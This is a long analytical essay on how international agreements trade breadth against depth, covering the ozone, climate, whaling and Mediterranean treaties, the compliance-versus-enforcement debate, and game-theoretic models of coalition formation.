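The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer is the usual example of a shallow treaty that quickly became deep. In 1985 it committed its parties to research, monitoring and the exchange of information, but did not require them to cut any chemical. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required industrialised members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. *The Paris Agreement* (Young, 2016) notes that the protocol now covers almost 100 chemicals. Both treaties have 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

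The ozone treaties, however, started shallow and fairly narrow. Only 28 parties signed the Vienna Convention, and the Montreal Protocol took effect with 29 states and the European Community. The founders deepened the commitments as they added members, and the demanding ones were already in place by the time most of the world joined.

The protocol also broke several of the transformational rules. It had targets and deadlines from the start. Members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical at a meeting, without ratification, and by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus. Adding a new chemical is harder because each country has to accept it. The protocol also penalised outsiders. Members had to stop buying the listed chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. Since the first members accounted for 82 percent of world consumption, an outsider could trade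 freely only with countries that made up the other 18 percent, and each new member shrank that market further. A growing membership therefore made staying out less attractive, whereas in Nordhaus's climate coalition without tariffs it makes leaving more attractive.

Penalties were not enough to bring in the largest developing countries. China and India stayed out at first, even though they would have had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

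Learning mattered too, though much of it happened outside the treaty. British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after governments had adopted the Vienna Convention. Young gives great weight to reports from the mid-1980s on the likely damage to health, which alarmed the public and strongly affected the negotiations. He also points to DuPont, an American company with about a quarter of the world market for these chemicals, which came to support a phase-out.

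Downs explains the DuPont story in terms of prices. The American producers had responded to the evidence against CFCs by developing substitutes, so they stood to gain from a ban and lobbied for one. But Young, whom Downs quotes elsewhere as a critic of enforcement, observes that companies find cheaper methods once they have to work out how to comply with a treaty, and that some of the alternatives to CFCs turned out to cost less than CFCs. A treaty can therefore change the prices that lead governments to change their positions. This is a good argument for starting with some agreement, but not obviously for starting with a weak one. A chemical company can plan a factory around a quantity and a date, which the Montreal Protocol specified and the Vienna Convention did not.

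### The climate treaties

The 1992 climate convention began with far more members than the Vienna Convention and has deepened much less. The first attempt to deepen it, the Kyoto Protocol, reduced its breadth, because the protocol gave binding targets only to industrialised countries and the United States never ratified it. Months before Kyoto, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries.

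According to Thompson, uncertainty about costs explains much of the flexibility in the original Kyoto text, but the changes governments made afterwards came from self-interest and bargaining power. For example, after the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, and Russia used that leverage to nearly double the credit it received for carbon absorbed by its forests. These members used later rounds of negotiation to weaken their commitments, whereas the transformational view is that members will use them to take on more.

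The Kyoto Protocol's first set of targets ended in 2012. Canada had withdrawn by then. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no new targets, and Young describes the remaining members as unwilling to accept stricter ones. The amendment containing the second set took effect on 31 December 2020, the day those targets expired. *The enduring credibility challenge of long term global environmental policy* (2026), a review, concludes that climate policy in the decades before the Paris Agreement lacked both clear global targets and adequate ways to make commitments credible.

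The Paris Agreement of 2015 returned to broad participation. Sabel and Victor (2016), in *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, regard the preceding years of top-down agreements as a failure. Governments then chose to let each country write its own pledge. They review their collective progress every five years, starting in 2023, and each new pledge is supposed to be stronger than the last. Paris follows the four transformational rules almost exactly. Nearly every state joined, the treaty sets no national targets, members decide by consensus, and the committee that deals with shortfalls must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

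Nobody can easily tell when such a treaty has deepened, because the pledges have no common unit. In the first round, the European Union promised to cut emissions by 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. The United States promised 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025. China promised that its emissions would peak by 2030 and that it would emit less for each unit of output.

The latest round of pledges, due in 2025, is the best test so far of whether the process works. About two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges. If governments carry them out in full, emissions in 2035 will be 11 to 15 percent lower than in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). To return to 1.5°C of warming by 2100, emissions would have to fall by 45 percent. The difference, called the emissions gap, is 16 billion tonnes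 a year, compared with total emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. This gap is measured against a new, easier standard, which accepts that temperatures will exceed 1.5°C for a time. Under the previous year's standard, it would have been 25 billion tonnes.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) finds that the new pledges have not changed its projection. If governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the world will still warm by 2.6°C by 2100. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that the UN's estimate is the same. Under current policies, warming would reach 2.7°C, slightly more than Climate Action Tracker projected from 2021 to 2024. The group concludes that climate action has essentially stalled for five years.

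The Paris Agreement looks better over a longer period. In late 2015 the same group projected warming of about 2.7°C if governments kept their first pledges and 3.6°C under the policies then in force. Pledges for the next decade or so have hardly improved in the eleven years since, but policies have caught up with them. Young cites a higher estimate for the first pledges, about 3.5°C, which would imply that the pledges have improved more. Some of the change may have come from governments gradually doing what they had told each other they would do, as defenders of a soft start would predict. The UN Environment Programme sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. But it also notes that solar and wind power have consistently spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and cheaper solar panels would have sold without any treaty.

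Soft terms have not kept every major emitter in climate agreements. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That same month, President Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention. Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice. Neither treaty penalizes countries for leaving.

### Why the ozone treaties deepened faster

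The two sets of treaties differ in at least five ways that could explain the outcomes.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Available within years, some cheaper than CFCs | Cheap for much electricity, still costly for uses such as aviation |
| Producers | A few chemical companies, which could sell the substitutes | Coal, oil and gas companies, many with no substitute to sell |
| Outsiders | Lose trade in the listed chemicals | Face no penalty under the treaties |
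| Payments | A fund covers the extra cost of switching | General promises of finance |
| How members deepen | They tighten a common schedule | Each government revises its own pledge |

A comparison of only two cases can't show how much each difference contributed, but the timing within each case helps a little. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol soon after the members agreed to pay, so payments probably explain part of its breadth. American producers expected to have substitutes before the deep cuts of 1990 and 1992, so cheap substitutes probably explain part of its depth.

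Young's account of whaling also points to substitutes. The whaling convention of 1946 began with generous quotas, because most of its members had active whaling industries. By 1982, when the members set the quotas to zero, other products had replaced most uses of whales, and Britain, the United States, Australia and the Netherlands had stopped whaling. But on the definition used here, the ban was deep only for the few countries that still hunted whales, and they resisted it. Norway objected and still hunts whales commercially, and Japan left the convention in 2019.

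The procedure for strengthening an agreement also matters, but having one is not enough. The Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants, such as the pesticide dieldrin, allows its members to add new chemicals to the original list of twelve. They have done so several times, though Young describes the process as complex and difficult. The climate treaties seem to have the opposite problem. Solar and wind power have become cheap and policies have improved, but the members have no common schedule to tighten in response, so each government has to decide separately to promise more. Young points out that keeping existing commitments is almost always the easiest course, because policymakers who have dealt with a problem once tend to move on to the next.

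Young expected fossil fuel companies to be the main obstacle to a stronger Paris Agreement, and thought a severe climate shock or a change in public attitudes might overcome them. He also suggested China, the European Union, India and the United States could put the world on the right path by acting together. That would amount to a small, deep agreement inside a broad and shallow one.

### The Mediterranean Action Plan

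In 1975, sixteen Mediterranean countries, including Israel and several of its Arab neighbours, adopted a joint plan against pollution, and a framework convention followed in 1976. Many scholars admired the plan as the work of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and persuade governments to act on it. The plan is an example of the transformational mechanism in a small region whose members had little else in common.

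In 1996, Downs and his co-authors called the plan "an embarrassing failure". They wrote that it had achieved consensus by removing any meaningful limits on dumping and had no means of enforcing the minimal limits that remained. Pollution had increased, fishermen were still killing dolphins and using illegally long drift nets, and the ecosystem was collapsing.

The paper's evidence, a single *New Scientist* article, is weaker than its wording suggests. The drift nets broke a rule of the European Union, which had fewer members and much stronger enforcement than the plan, so they are a poor illustration of the problems with broad, shallow agreements. The rise in pollution doesn't show that the plan had no effect, either. By the paper's own definition, the test is how much more pollution there would have been without the plan, and the coast's population was growing fast.

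The plan has deepened since then, but slowly. Its members adopted stricter rules on pollution from land in 1996, but these took effect only in 2008. In 2021 they agreed to propose a limit of 0.1 percent on the sulphur in ships' fuel, down from 0.5 percent. The limit has applied throughout the Mediterranean since May 2025. They put it into force through the International Maritime Organization, whose rules allow port authorities to detain ships that don't comply.

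## Does good compliance with a shallow agreement show that it can deepen?

Most governments keep most of the promises they make in treaties. If they do so out of habit, members that keep easy promises will probably keep hard ones too, and founders who start broad and shallow can deepen the agreement later with some confidence. But if governments keep their promises mainly because the promises are easy, a good early record is a poor guide to how they will behave when the commitments become harder to keep.

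### The managerial view

Two American lawyers, Chayes and Chayes (1993), give the best-known defence of the first view in *On Compliance*. They argue that states generally mean to do what they have agreed to do. They offer this as a working assumption and doubt that anyone could prove it by counting. It is unclear, for instance, how to score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan. They find the assumption plausible partly because no state has to sign a treaty that doesn't suit it. Governments also lack the time to reassess every commitment, so officials tend to follow the existing rule, and most officials believe that the law binds them.

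Chayes and Chayes rarely attribute states' noncompliance to deliberate cheating. Sometimes the treaty is vague. The GATT banned import quotas, so the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese steelmakers to adopt nominally voluntary limits on their sales to the United States, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that was legal under the GATT. Sometimes a government lacks money or expertise. Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC consumption, and most of the rest were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Large economic changes also take time, so a state can miss its target while moving towards it.

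On this view, other members should clarify the rule, help the struggling state, and publicise its conduct so that it has to explain itself. Supporters consider sanctions expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use. Downs and colleagues call this the managerial school. It overlaps with the transformational view, but is mainly about how states come to keep the commitments they already have.

Chayes and Chayes also defend starting with low demands and raising them with experience. Besides the ozone treaties, they cite the European treaties on air pollution, which began in 1979 with a general promise to cooperate and added limits on sulphur in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988. The sulphur limit, set by the Helsinki Protocol, is a weak example because most of the 30 percent cut it required would have happened anyway.

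### The school orchestra

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is good and punishment is rare, but they deny that this makes punishment unnecessary. They explain why with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that cut nothing. The players make few mistakes in either, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she has not considered whether the orchestras that rehearse less have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

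Governments seldom spend years negotiating a commitment that they expect members to break, so if they can't agree on penalties, they write one that members will keep anyway. A researcher who surveys the resulting treaties will find high compliance and few penalties, even if every deeper treaty would have failed.

Chayes and Chayes describe the same process themselves. They note that important states may reject strict rules if they doubt others will comply, which may lead to "a looser, more general engagement". They hope governments will then take the problem more seriously. That may happen, but high compliance with the looser treaty is no evidence that it will.

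They also mention, in a footnote, that members of the whaling convention kept fully to its generous quotas while the whale population crashed. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, adds that this record was worse than it seemed, because the Soviet Union appears to have falsified its figures.

### Why deeper tariff cuts need longer punishments

The orchestra story shows only that high compliance could be misleading. To show why deeper commitments should be harder to keep, Downs and colleagues model two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff on the other's goods. They face a prisoner's dilemma, but they can hold each other to a deal by threatening to return to that tariff for a number of periods after any breach. Each country values a gain in the next period at 95 percent of the same gain now.

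A treaty that cuts both tariffs by 5 percent, from 100 to 95, needs a threatened punishment lasting two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments. Even if the countries threaten never to cooperate again, the deepest cut they can sustain is 37.19 percent, which leaves the tariffs at about 63.

The ceiling exists because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains from cooperating. At 100 percent, each government already has the tariff that suits it best, so it loses very little by giving up the first few points, but it loses more with each further point. In the approximation in the paper's appendix, the gain from cheating grows with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut makes cheating four times as tempting, while the gain from cooperating rises much more slowly.

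The payoffs in this table are invented, but they have the same form as the model's and give nearly the same ceiling.

| Cut in both tariffs | Gain per period if both comply | Extra gain from cheating for one period | Punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4.7 | 7.5 | 2 periods |
| 10 percent | 8.9 | 30 | 4 periods |
| 20 percent | 15.6 | 120 | 11 periods |
| 30 percent | 20.0 | 270 | 25 periods |
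| 40 percent | 22.2 | 480 | No length is enough |

A country that cheats on the 5 percent cut gains 7.5 at once, then loses 4.7 in each of the next two periods. Those losses are equal to about 8.7 today, so cheating leaves it worse off. If it cheated on a 40 percent cut, it would gain 480 at once, then lose 22.2 in every future period. Because later losses count for less, they would total only 19 times one period's loss, or about 422 today, so cheating would leave it better off.

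The figure of 37.19 percent depends on the payoffs and has no special meaning for real tariffs. It would be higher if governments cared more about the future. They could also exceed it by threatening to withhold something other than low tariffs, such as a loan or a place in another agreement, as long as the cheater would lose at least as much as it gained. A threat strong enough for a shallow treaty can be far too weak for a deeper one, and this more general result depends much less on the exact numbers.

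### What a good record predicts

Suppose all ten states on the polluted sea have kept to the limit of 85 tonnes for a decade, but only four of them would have accepted a limit of 40. Their compliance doesn't show which states would have accepted the lower limit, because all ten have the same record. Similarly, if the Seoul commitments required only what AI companies would have done anyway, keeping them wouldn't show which companies would accept stricter ones.

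A good record still shows that a state can measure its discharges, report them and make its factories obey, all of which a stricter limit would also require. A breach is more informative, because a state that can't keep to 85 tonnes is unlikely to keep to 40 without help. But neither is much evidence of how a state that can comply would behave once cheating became profitable.

Members who want to deepen a treaty may therefore need penalties it has never had. In the table, raising the cut from 5 to 20 percent increases the necessary punishment from 2 periods to 11. If the founders followed the transformational rules, the treaty has no penalties, and adding them requires near unanimity. States that expect to be tempted to cheat have good reason to refuse the change.

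Downs and colleagues think something like this kept the GATT's penalties weak. Any government might one day face a recession and an industry demanding protection, and its leaders wanted to be able to give in without too heavy a penalty. One solution is to admit only states that will seldom need to cheat, and let them set and enforce stricter terms. But Downs and colleagues say they don't know whether governments have to choose between solving a problem aggressively and building a broad community of states.

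The GATT's later history is more encouraging for those who start broad. Under its old rules, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When more than a hundred governments agreed to create the World Trade Organization in 1994, they made rulings take effect unless every member objects. Downs and his co-authors cite this change as evidence that depth requires enforcement, because they believe governments would not have accepted deeper commitments without it. The change is also evidence that a large membership can agree to penalties that the founders did not rely on, though this took 47 years.

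### Enforcement and depth in fifty treaties

Downs looked for the same connection in the fifty environmental agreements that he used to compare the transformational and sequential approaches. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five had provisions too vague to classify, and ten referred to specific sanctions, fines or enforcement under domestic law. His team scored each agreement separately for enforcement and depth. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, so deeper agreements generally had stronger enforcement.

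This is a strong correlation, but it can't show that enforcement made the agreements deep. States that already want to do a great deal may accept penalties readily because they don't expect to suffer them. A third factor could also explain both depth and enforcement. For example, a few rich neighbours that trust one another's courts might find it easier to agree on strict limits and on fines. Downs uses the result mainly to show that governments behave as if enforcement matters for deep agreements, and he concedes that they could be wrong. To test whether they are right, he would need many deep agreements that differed only in their enforcement, but governments rarely write deep agreements without enforcement.

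Another difficulty is that the depth scores reflect changes in behaviour, so a demanding treaty that members ignored would have counted as shallow. The correlation therefore mixes what governments promised with what they did. It also partly repeats the earlier comparison, because the seven sequential agreements are among the fifty.

Individual treaties that demand a lot but have weak enforcement provide a more direct test. Eleven international fisheries commissions set ambitious limits that they could barely enforce, and members often broke them. The offenders included rich countries that could have monitored their own boats but saw little point while other fleets ignored the rules. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which limits several air pollutants in Europe, also fits the managerial explanations badly. Some members missed their targets even though the text is clear and they had enough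 time to prepare. States with more political capacity complied no better than the rest.

Downs suspects that even a treaty's vagueness or a government's weakness may be deliberate. Negotiators often leave a clause vague because they couldn't agree on it, in which case trying to clarify it will restart the argument. A government may employ few inspectors because its voters don't care about the problem. If other members respond by sending money, they risk showing everyone that a government can get money by falling short of its commitments.

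### The managerial reply

Chayes and Chayes can point to the rules on oil tankers, where compliance rose sharply after governments changed what they regulated. A 1954 treaty limited the oil that tankers could discharge with their ballast and washing water. Nobody could see what a captain did on the high seas, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit, or more. In 1978, governments instead required new tankers to carry ballast water in tanks separate from the oil. These tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, but Chayes and Chayes put compliance at close to 100 percent. They emphasise that shipping authorities could easily check the equipment.

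Downs and colleagues cite the same case as evidence for enforcement. The new rules allowed ports to detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and each day in detention cost its operator about $20,000. Raustiala replies that ports rarely used this power. He gives more credit to shipbuilders and to classification societies, the private bodies that certify ships, though neither had any legal duty to enforce the treaty.

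The rarity of detention doesn't show whether the threat of it mattered, because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out. But the managerial school is right that a well-designed rule can leave little chance to cheat. In the tariff model, a country can always cheat for one period before the other reacts, whereas a shipowner can hardly cheat if the shipyard fits separate tanks as standard. If the founders of an agreement can find a rule of this kind, they can deepen the agreement with much less punishment than the model implies. The tanker rules also show that good compliance need not come before a deeper agreement. Shipowners had broken the old limits for more than twenty years before governments adopted a costlier rule that worked.

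The evidence that assistance alone improves compliance comes mostly from obligations that are easy to meet. Many members of the Montreal Protocol failed to report their CFC consumption, so the others set up a group of experts and the secretariat worked hard to help, with some success. But filing a report is far easier than closing a factory. In the more demanding cases that Chayes and Chayes discuss, threats accompanied persuasion. Japan accepted a ban on ivory imports in 1989 after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and other governments suggested that Japan might lose the right to host the next conference. Japan agreed to a temporary halt to whaling only when the United States threatened sanctions.

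### Measuring change instead of compliance

Raustiala thinks both sides can focus too much on compliance. He cares about effectiveness, which is much the same as depth de facto, and a rule can be effective even when most people break it. Los Angeles, for example, has repeatedly failed to meet the American limit for ozone in city air. But the number of days above the limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999, and he attributes part of that drop to the Clean Air Act.

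Suppose that all ten states on the polluted sea accept a limit of 40 tonnes but cut their discharges only to 60. None of them complies, yet each discharges 30 tonnes less than it would have without the treaty. Full compliance with the limit of 85 tonnes reduces each state's discharge by only 5. Governments that want a perfect compliance record therefore have a reason to leave an agreement shallow. If members deepen a treaty and compliance falls, they may still have achieved more than before, provided that the breaches don't lead others to give up.

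*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's review of 224 studies, is the broadest evidence on what treaties change. It reports that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended results, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that showed promise for making other kinds of treaty more effective. That favours Downs, though trade agreements have the further advantage that members can withhold their benefits from a state that cheats. The review also gives some support to Chayes and Chayes, because the treaties that had an effect seem to have worked more by socialising governments and changing norms than through slow legal processes.

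## Must an agreement become shallower as members join?

The founders of the sea treaty could limit four states to 40 tonnes and the other six to 85 in the same agreement. This would keep out 230 tonnes of phosphorus a year, compared with 200 if the four acted alone and 50 if all ten adopted the weaker limit. Gilligan argues that founders can often vary members' obligations in this way, and that the trade-off between breadth and depth comes from models in which every member must adopt the same policy. A state that wants to keep polluting doesn't want its neighbours to pollute too, so relaxing their limits doesn't help persuade it to join.

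He mainly criticizes the voting model with 31 states. He points out that a common level can even let the keenest members do less than they would have done alone. In that model, State 1 wanted a cut of 31 percent but could comply with a cut of 27 percent. Something similar happened in the European Community, whose members had to charge outsiders the same tariffs. Some raised their duties on frozen chicken to match the common rate, and the United States retaliated in the Chicken War.

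### A treaty among five polluters

In Gilligan's main example, four states each prefer to emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth prefers to emit 2. Each wants the others to emit none. A state's loss is the square of the gap between its own pollution and the level it prefers, plus the square of each other state's pollution. Without a treaty, the five emit 6 units in total.

One state proposes a treaty that lists the members and sets a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, all five pollute as before for one period, and then a state drawn at random makes the next proposal. The proposer therefore offers the others just enough to make them sign now instead of waiting, or a little more if they would otherwise cheat later.

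| Pollution | No treaty | All five join | Fifth state left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, the proposer | 1 | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.11 | 0.333 |
| State 5 | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 2.182 | 3.465 |

Leaving out the fifth and least willing state makes three of the four remaining members cut less, because the treaty is then worth less to them. When the fifth state joins, it reduces its pollution by only a third, from 2 units to 1.34, but this lowers the damage it does to each of the others from 4 units to about 1.8. States 2, 3 and 4 each gain 2.2 from that cut, so the proposer can ask more of them. They will still sign, because each loses only about 0.35 by lowering its own pollution from 0.333 to 0.11. Their extra cuts also benefit one another, which lets the proposer ask for a little more again.

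The proposer takes part of the gain by polluting slightly more. Even so, the average member cuts 0.76 units in the treaty of five and 0.63 in the treaty of four, so the broader agreement is also deeper.

The burden is uneven. States 2, 3 and 4 cut by 89 percent and state 5 by 33 percent, because state 5 suffers less without a treaty and so can hold out. The proposer also has an advantage. Even if all five states were identical, the proposer would pollute 0.486 and the others 0.25. The model ignores that a real government might reject such terms as unfair even though they would leave it better off.

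### Would the fifth state sign?

State 5 would rather stay out, since its loss is 0.74 as a member and 0.55 as an outsider that benefits from the others' cuts. It signs only because the model requires unanimity among the invited states. If it refuses, the other four don't go ahead, so refusing only causes a delay in which everyone pollutes as before.

Gilligan acknowledges that this is a limitation. Real treaties usually take effect once a set number of states have ratified them, and the Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States. The founders could try to create unanimity by threatening to do nothing unless state 5 joins, but state 5 would have little reason to believe them, because it knows the others would do better to proceed without it if it refused for good. The proposer's loss is 7 with no treaty and 4.62 with a treaty of four.

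Comparing the two treaties requires another artificial assumption. Gilligan has to suppose that the other four states can commit themselves to excluding state 5, because no proposer would choose to leave it out. The proposer could invite state 5 on terms that let it go on emitting 2 units, without making anyone worse off. This assumption matters less than unanimity, since he needs it only to describe the treaty of four. His result is a good reason not to turn away a state that will accept some limit, but it doesn't solve the problem of a state that prefers to stay outside, which is the usual problem in climate agreements.

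### When every member must make the same effort

Stone and colleagues largely accept Gilligan's logic. In their model too, a treaty with a separate quota for each country could bring in every state. They set such treaties aside as unrealistic, because bargaining over individual quotas is slow and governments usually settle on a general rule, such as an equal percentage cut or contributions in line with economic size. They argue that even Kyoto's uneven targets came out of arguments about general rules, such as how much credit to give for forests. They therefore disagree with Gilligan mostly about how far founders can tailor commitments in practice.

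In one model, a leading state chooses the members and demands the same effort from each. The effort is equally burdensome for every state, but a large state's effort produces more. If a member shirks, the leader stops the whole project for a time. A small state's contribution has little effect on the benefits it receives, so it has more to gain by shirking and will stay only if the leader demands less.

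A new member makes the project more valuable to everyone, so stopping the project becomes a worse punishment and the leader can demand more effort. But if the new member is very small, the leader may have to demand less to keep it. Which effect is larger depends on the sizes of the states. This table shows the effort the leader would demand in three imaginary worlds. Each has five states besides the leader, and their combined size is the same in all three.

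| Sizes of the five states | Two largest join | Three largest | Four largest | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.85, 0.25, 0.07, 0.02 | 14.47 | 14.40 | 13.99 | 13.89 |
| 0.85, 0.75, 0.25, 0.17, 0.02 | 12.34 | 12.53 | 14.98 | 13.89 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.17, 0.12 | 10.45 | 10.87 | 13.07 | 14.88 |

Each new member makes the agreement shallower in the first world and deeper in the third. In the second, the agreement deepens until the tiny fifth state joins, and the leader does slightly better by leaving that state out. So the trade-off can be absent even when all members must make the same effort, as long as none is much less able to contribute than the rest.

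Stone and his co-authors also simulated thousands of worlds with different leaders. Larger leaders demanded more and kept fewer members. In worlds with many small states, the demand rose from 1.80 with the smallest leader to 2.86 with the largest, while the members' share of the other states' combined size fell from 44 to 32 percent. A large leader contributes so much that it would lose heavily by stopping the project, so small states doubt that it would stop just to punish them. The United States faced this problem with foreign aid early in the Cold War, when it paid for almost all of it. It could credibly make its own aid conditional on its allies' aid only after their economies had grown.

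### What separate terms cost

Founders who want reluctant states to join often have to offer them something, such as money, technology or access to a market. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, compare making every state the same offer with negotiating separate deals. A uniform offer has to satisfy the most reluctant member, so it gives all the others more than they need to join. They call this excess the member surplus. Separate deals avoid it, but each one takes time and money to negotiate and enforce.

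Suppose five states would join a treaty for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 million euros, and each set of negotiations costs 4 million.

| Offer | Payments | Negotiations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million to all five | 50 | 4 | 54 million |
| A separate deal with each | 20 | 20 | 40 million |
| 4 million to four, a separate deal with the fifth | 26 | 8 | 34 million |
| 4 million to four, fifth left out | 16 | 4 | 20 million |

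The mixed arrangement is the cheapest way to include everyone. Under it, the fifth state adds 14 million to the bill, compared with 34 million under a uniform offer, so founders limited to uniform terms would be much more likely to leave that state out. Thompson and Verdier expect the part of an agreement that applies equally to all members to be shallow, with the deeper obligations in separate deals. They also expect founders to exclude the most states when reluctance varies widely among states and negotiations are expensive.

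These calculations assume that the founders know each state's price. If they don't, the state that would join for 1 million has good reason to ask for 10 million. The founders would then pay every state the highest price and fund five negotiations as well, so they would do better to return to a uniform offer. Gilligan's proposer also knows exactly what each state will accept. Hidden costs are therefore a serious problem for his argument, because they can lead founders back to the common terms that create the trade-off.

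The Kyoto Protocol's separate targets were a form of tailoring, as were the extra forest credits that the European Union conceded to Japan, Canada and Russia to persuade them to ratify. As Gilligan would expect, the European Union didn't have to weaken its own targets to make these concessions. But the concessions did reduce what the other three had to do, and a state that joins without having to do anything broadens an agreement only nominally. Russia's target had been undemanding even before the concessions.

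Foreign investment fits the theory better. Governments have signed more than 2,700 bilateral treaties to protect it, and 176 countries have at least one. The treaties follow a standard outline, which keeps negotiating costs low, but details such as how disputes are handled vary by country. Human rights treaties, by contrast, apply the same terms to everyone, and most have more than a hundred members. Thompson and Verdier explain that abuses in one country do relatively little direct harm to others, so the founders were unwilling to give up much for deeper commitments. But Thompson and Verdier judged the costs in each field themselves, so these cases illustrate the theory more than they test it.

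### Free riding among identical countries

Different commitments are useful when states want different things. But the trade-off between depth and membership can also appear among identical countries. Nordhaus's ten identical countries, for example, could form stable coalitions of only two or three. Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024) shows that shallower agreements can attract more members because a country saves less by staying out.

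*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* explores this using a weight between zero and one that each member must give to the other members' welfare when deciding how much to contribute. At a weight of one, a member values the others' welfare as much as its own, which the paper compares to the Kyoto Protocol. A lower weight is more like the Paris Agreement, in which governments mostly follow their own interests. In the model, countries can join or leave at any time.

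A high number produces narrow, deep and lasting agreements, and a low number produces broad, shallow and short-lived ones. Yet every country is better off under the broad agreements, because the extra members more than make up for each member doing less and the agreement ending sooner. So in this model, the fact that narrow, deep agreements last longer is not a reason to prefer them.

The model also gives little support to starting broad and deepening later, because the weight stays the same throughout and the loose agreement never becomes more demanding. Membership grows only if the countries know that the game will end at some date, and otherwise it stays constant. The model also assumes that each extra unit of effort costs the same and brings the same benefit, whereas the last cuts in emissions are usually the most expensive.

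Free riding and uniform commitments are separate sources of the trade-off between an agreement's depth and the size of its membership. Gilligan removes free riding by requiring unanimity, and removes the other source by letting members make different commitments. Founders who can vary commitments but can't require unanimity may still find that a deeper agreement has fewer members.

### Evidence from 211 environmental treaties

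Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, looked for the trade-off in 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They recorded whether each text had features such as numerical targets, enforcement or financial aid. They estimated how each feature affected the number of countries that had ratified by 2006, allowing for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

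| Feature of the treaty | Estimated effect on ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific obligations | −30 percent |
| Monitoring | +6 percent, not statistically significant |
| Enforcement | +6 percent, not statistically significant |
| Dispute settlement | +29 percent |
| Assistance open to all members | +79 percent |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648 percent |
| Its own secretariat | −34 percent |

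The effects multiply, so if a treaty with none of these features would attract 20 countries, specific obligations would reduce that to 14, and then adding assistance for developing countries would raise it to about 105. Bernauer and his co-authors conclude that governments don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract members.

The estimates for monitoring and enforcement are too imprecise to show that these features are harmless. The margin of error for enforcement runs from about 22 percent fewer ratifications to 44 percent more. The study also treats all enforcement provisions alike, and Bernauer and colleagues concede that most may be too weak to deter governments from joining. A government could ratify a treaty with token penalties but refuse one with real fines. The result for dispute settlement has a similar weakness. Treaties that refer disputes to an outside body, such as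 the International Court of Justice, attracted significantly more members, but those with elaborate procedures of their own did not.

The effect of specific obligations is clearer, though its plausible range is 4 to 49 percent. But a specific obligation is not necessarily a deep one. The limit of 85 tonnes, for example, requires very little. Ratifications are also an imperfect measure of breadth. Most of the 109 that the study counts for the Kyoto Protocol came from countries that had no binding targets.

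The 648 percent figure almost certainly exaggerates the effect of assistance. Negotiators are most likely to offer aid to poor countries when they need nearly every country to join, and such treaties would probably have had many members anyway. The sample also includes a European convention on transporting animals, which most developing countries had little reason to join and whose negotiators had little reason to offer them aid. Part of the estimated effect may just be the difference between these two kinds of treaty. Still, the Montreal Protocol's fund is direct evidence that payments can bring in large countries, so the direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size.

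Selection is a bigger problem for testing whether breadth reduces depth, because the sample contains only treaties that governments managed to conclude. If negotiators abandoned a demanding treaty because too few states would accept it, or weakened it until nearly all of them would, the depth was lost before the study's data begin. Bernauer and his co-authors reply that if negotiators always adjusted treaties to suit everyone, ratifications would not range from 1 to 180. They also find similar effects among rich and poor countries and among democracies and autocracies. These checks make it unlikely that bargaining explains everything, but Bernauer and his co-authors accept that it may have hidden part of the deterrent effect of specific obligations. They also accept that a trade-off may exist when governments negotiate, which is when founders choose between a broad start and a deep one.

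Chacha and Nussipov (2021), in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, studied the founding stage more directly, using 234 agreements that gave members better trading terms than outsiders received. Among first agreements between several states, those with more members were shallower. This trade-off did not appear in follow-up agreements or in agreements between a regional bloc and an outside partner, where the bloc negotiates almost like a single country.

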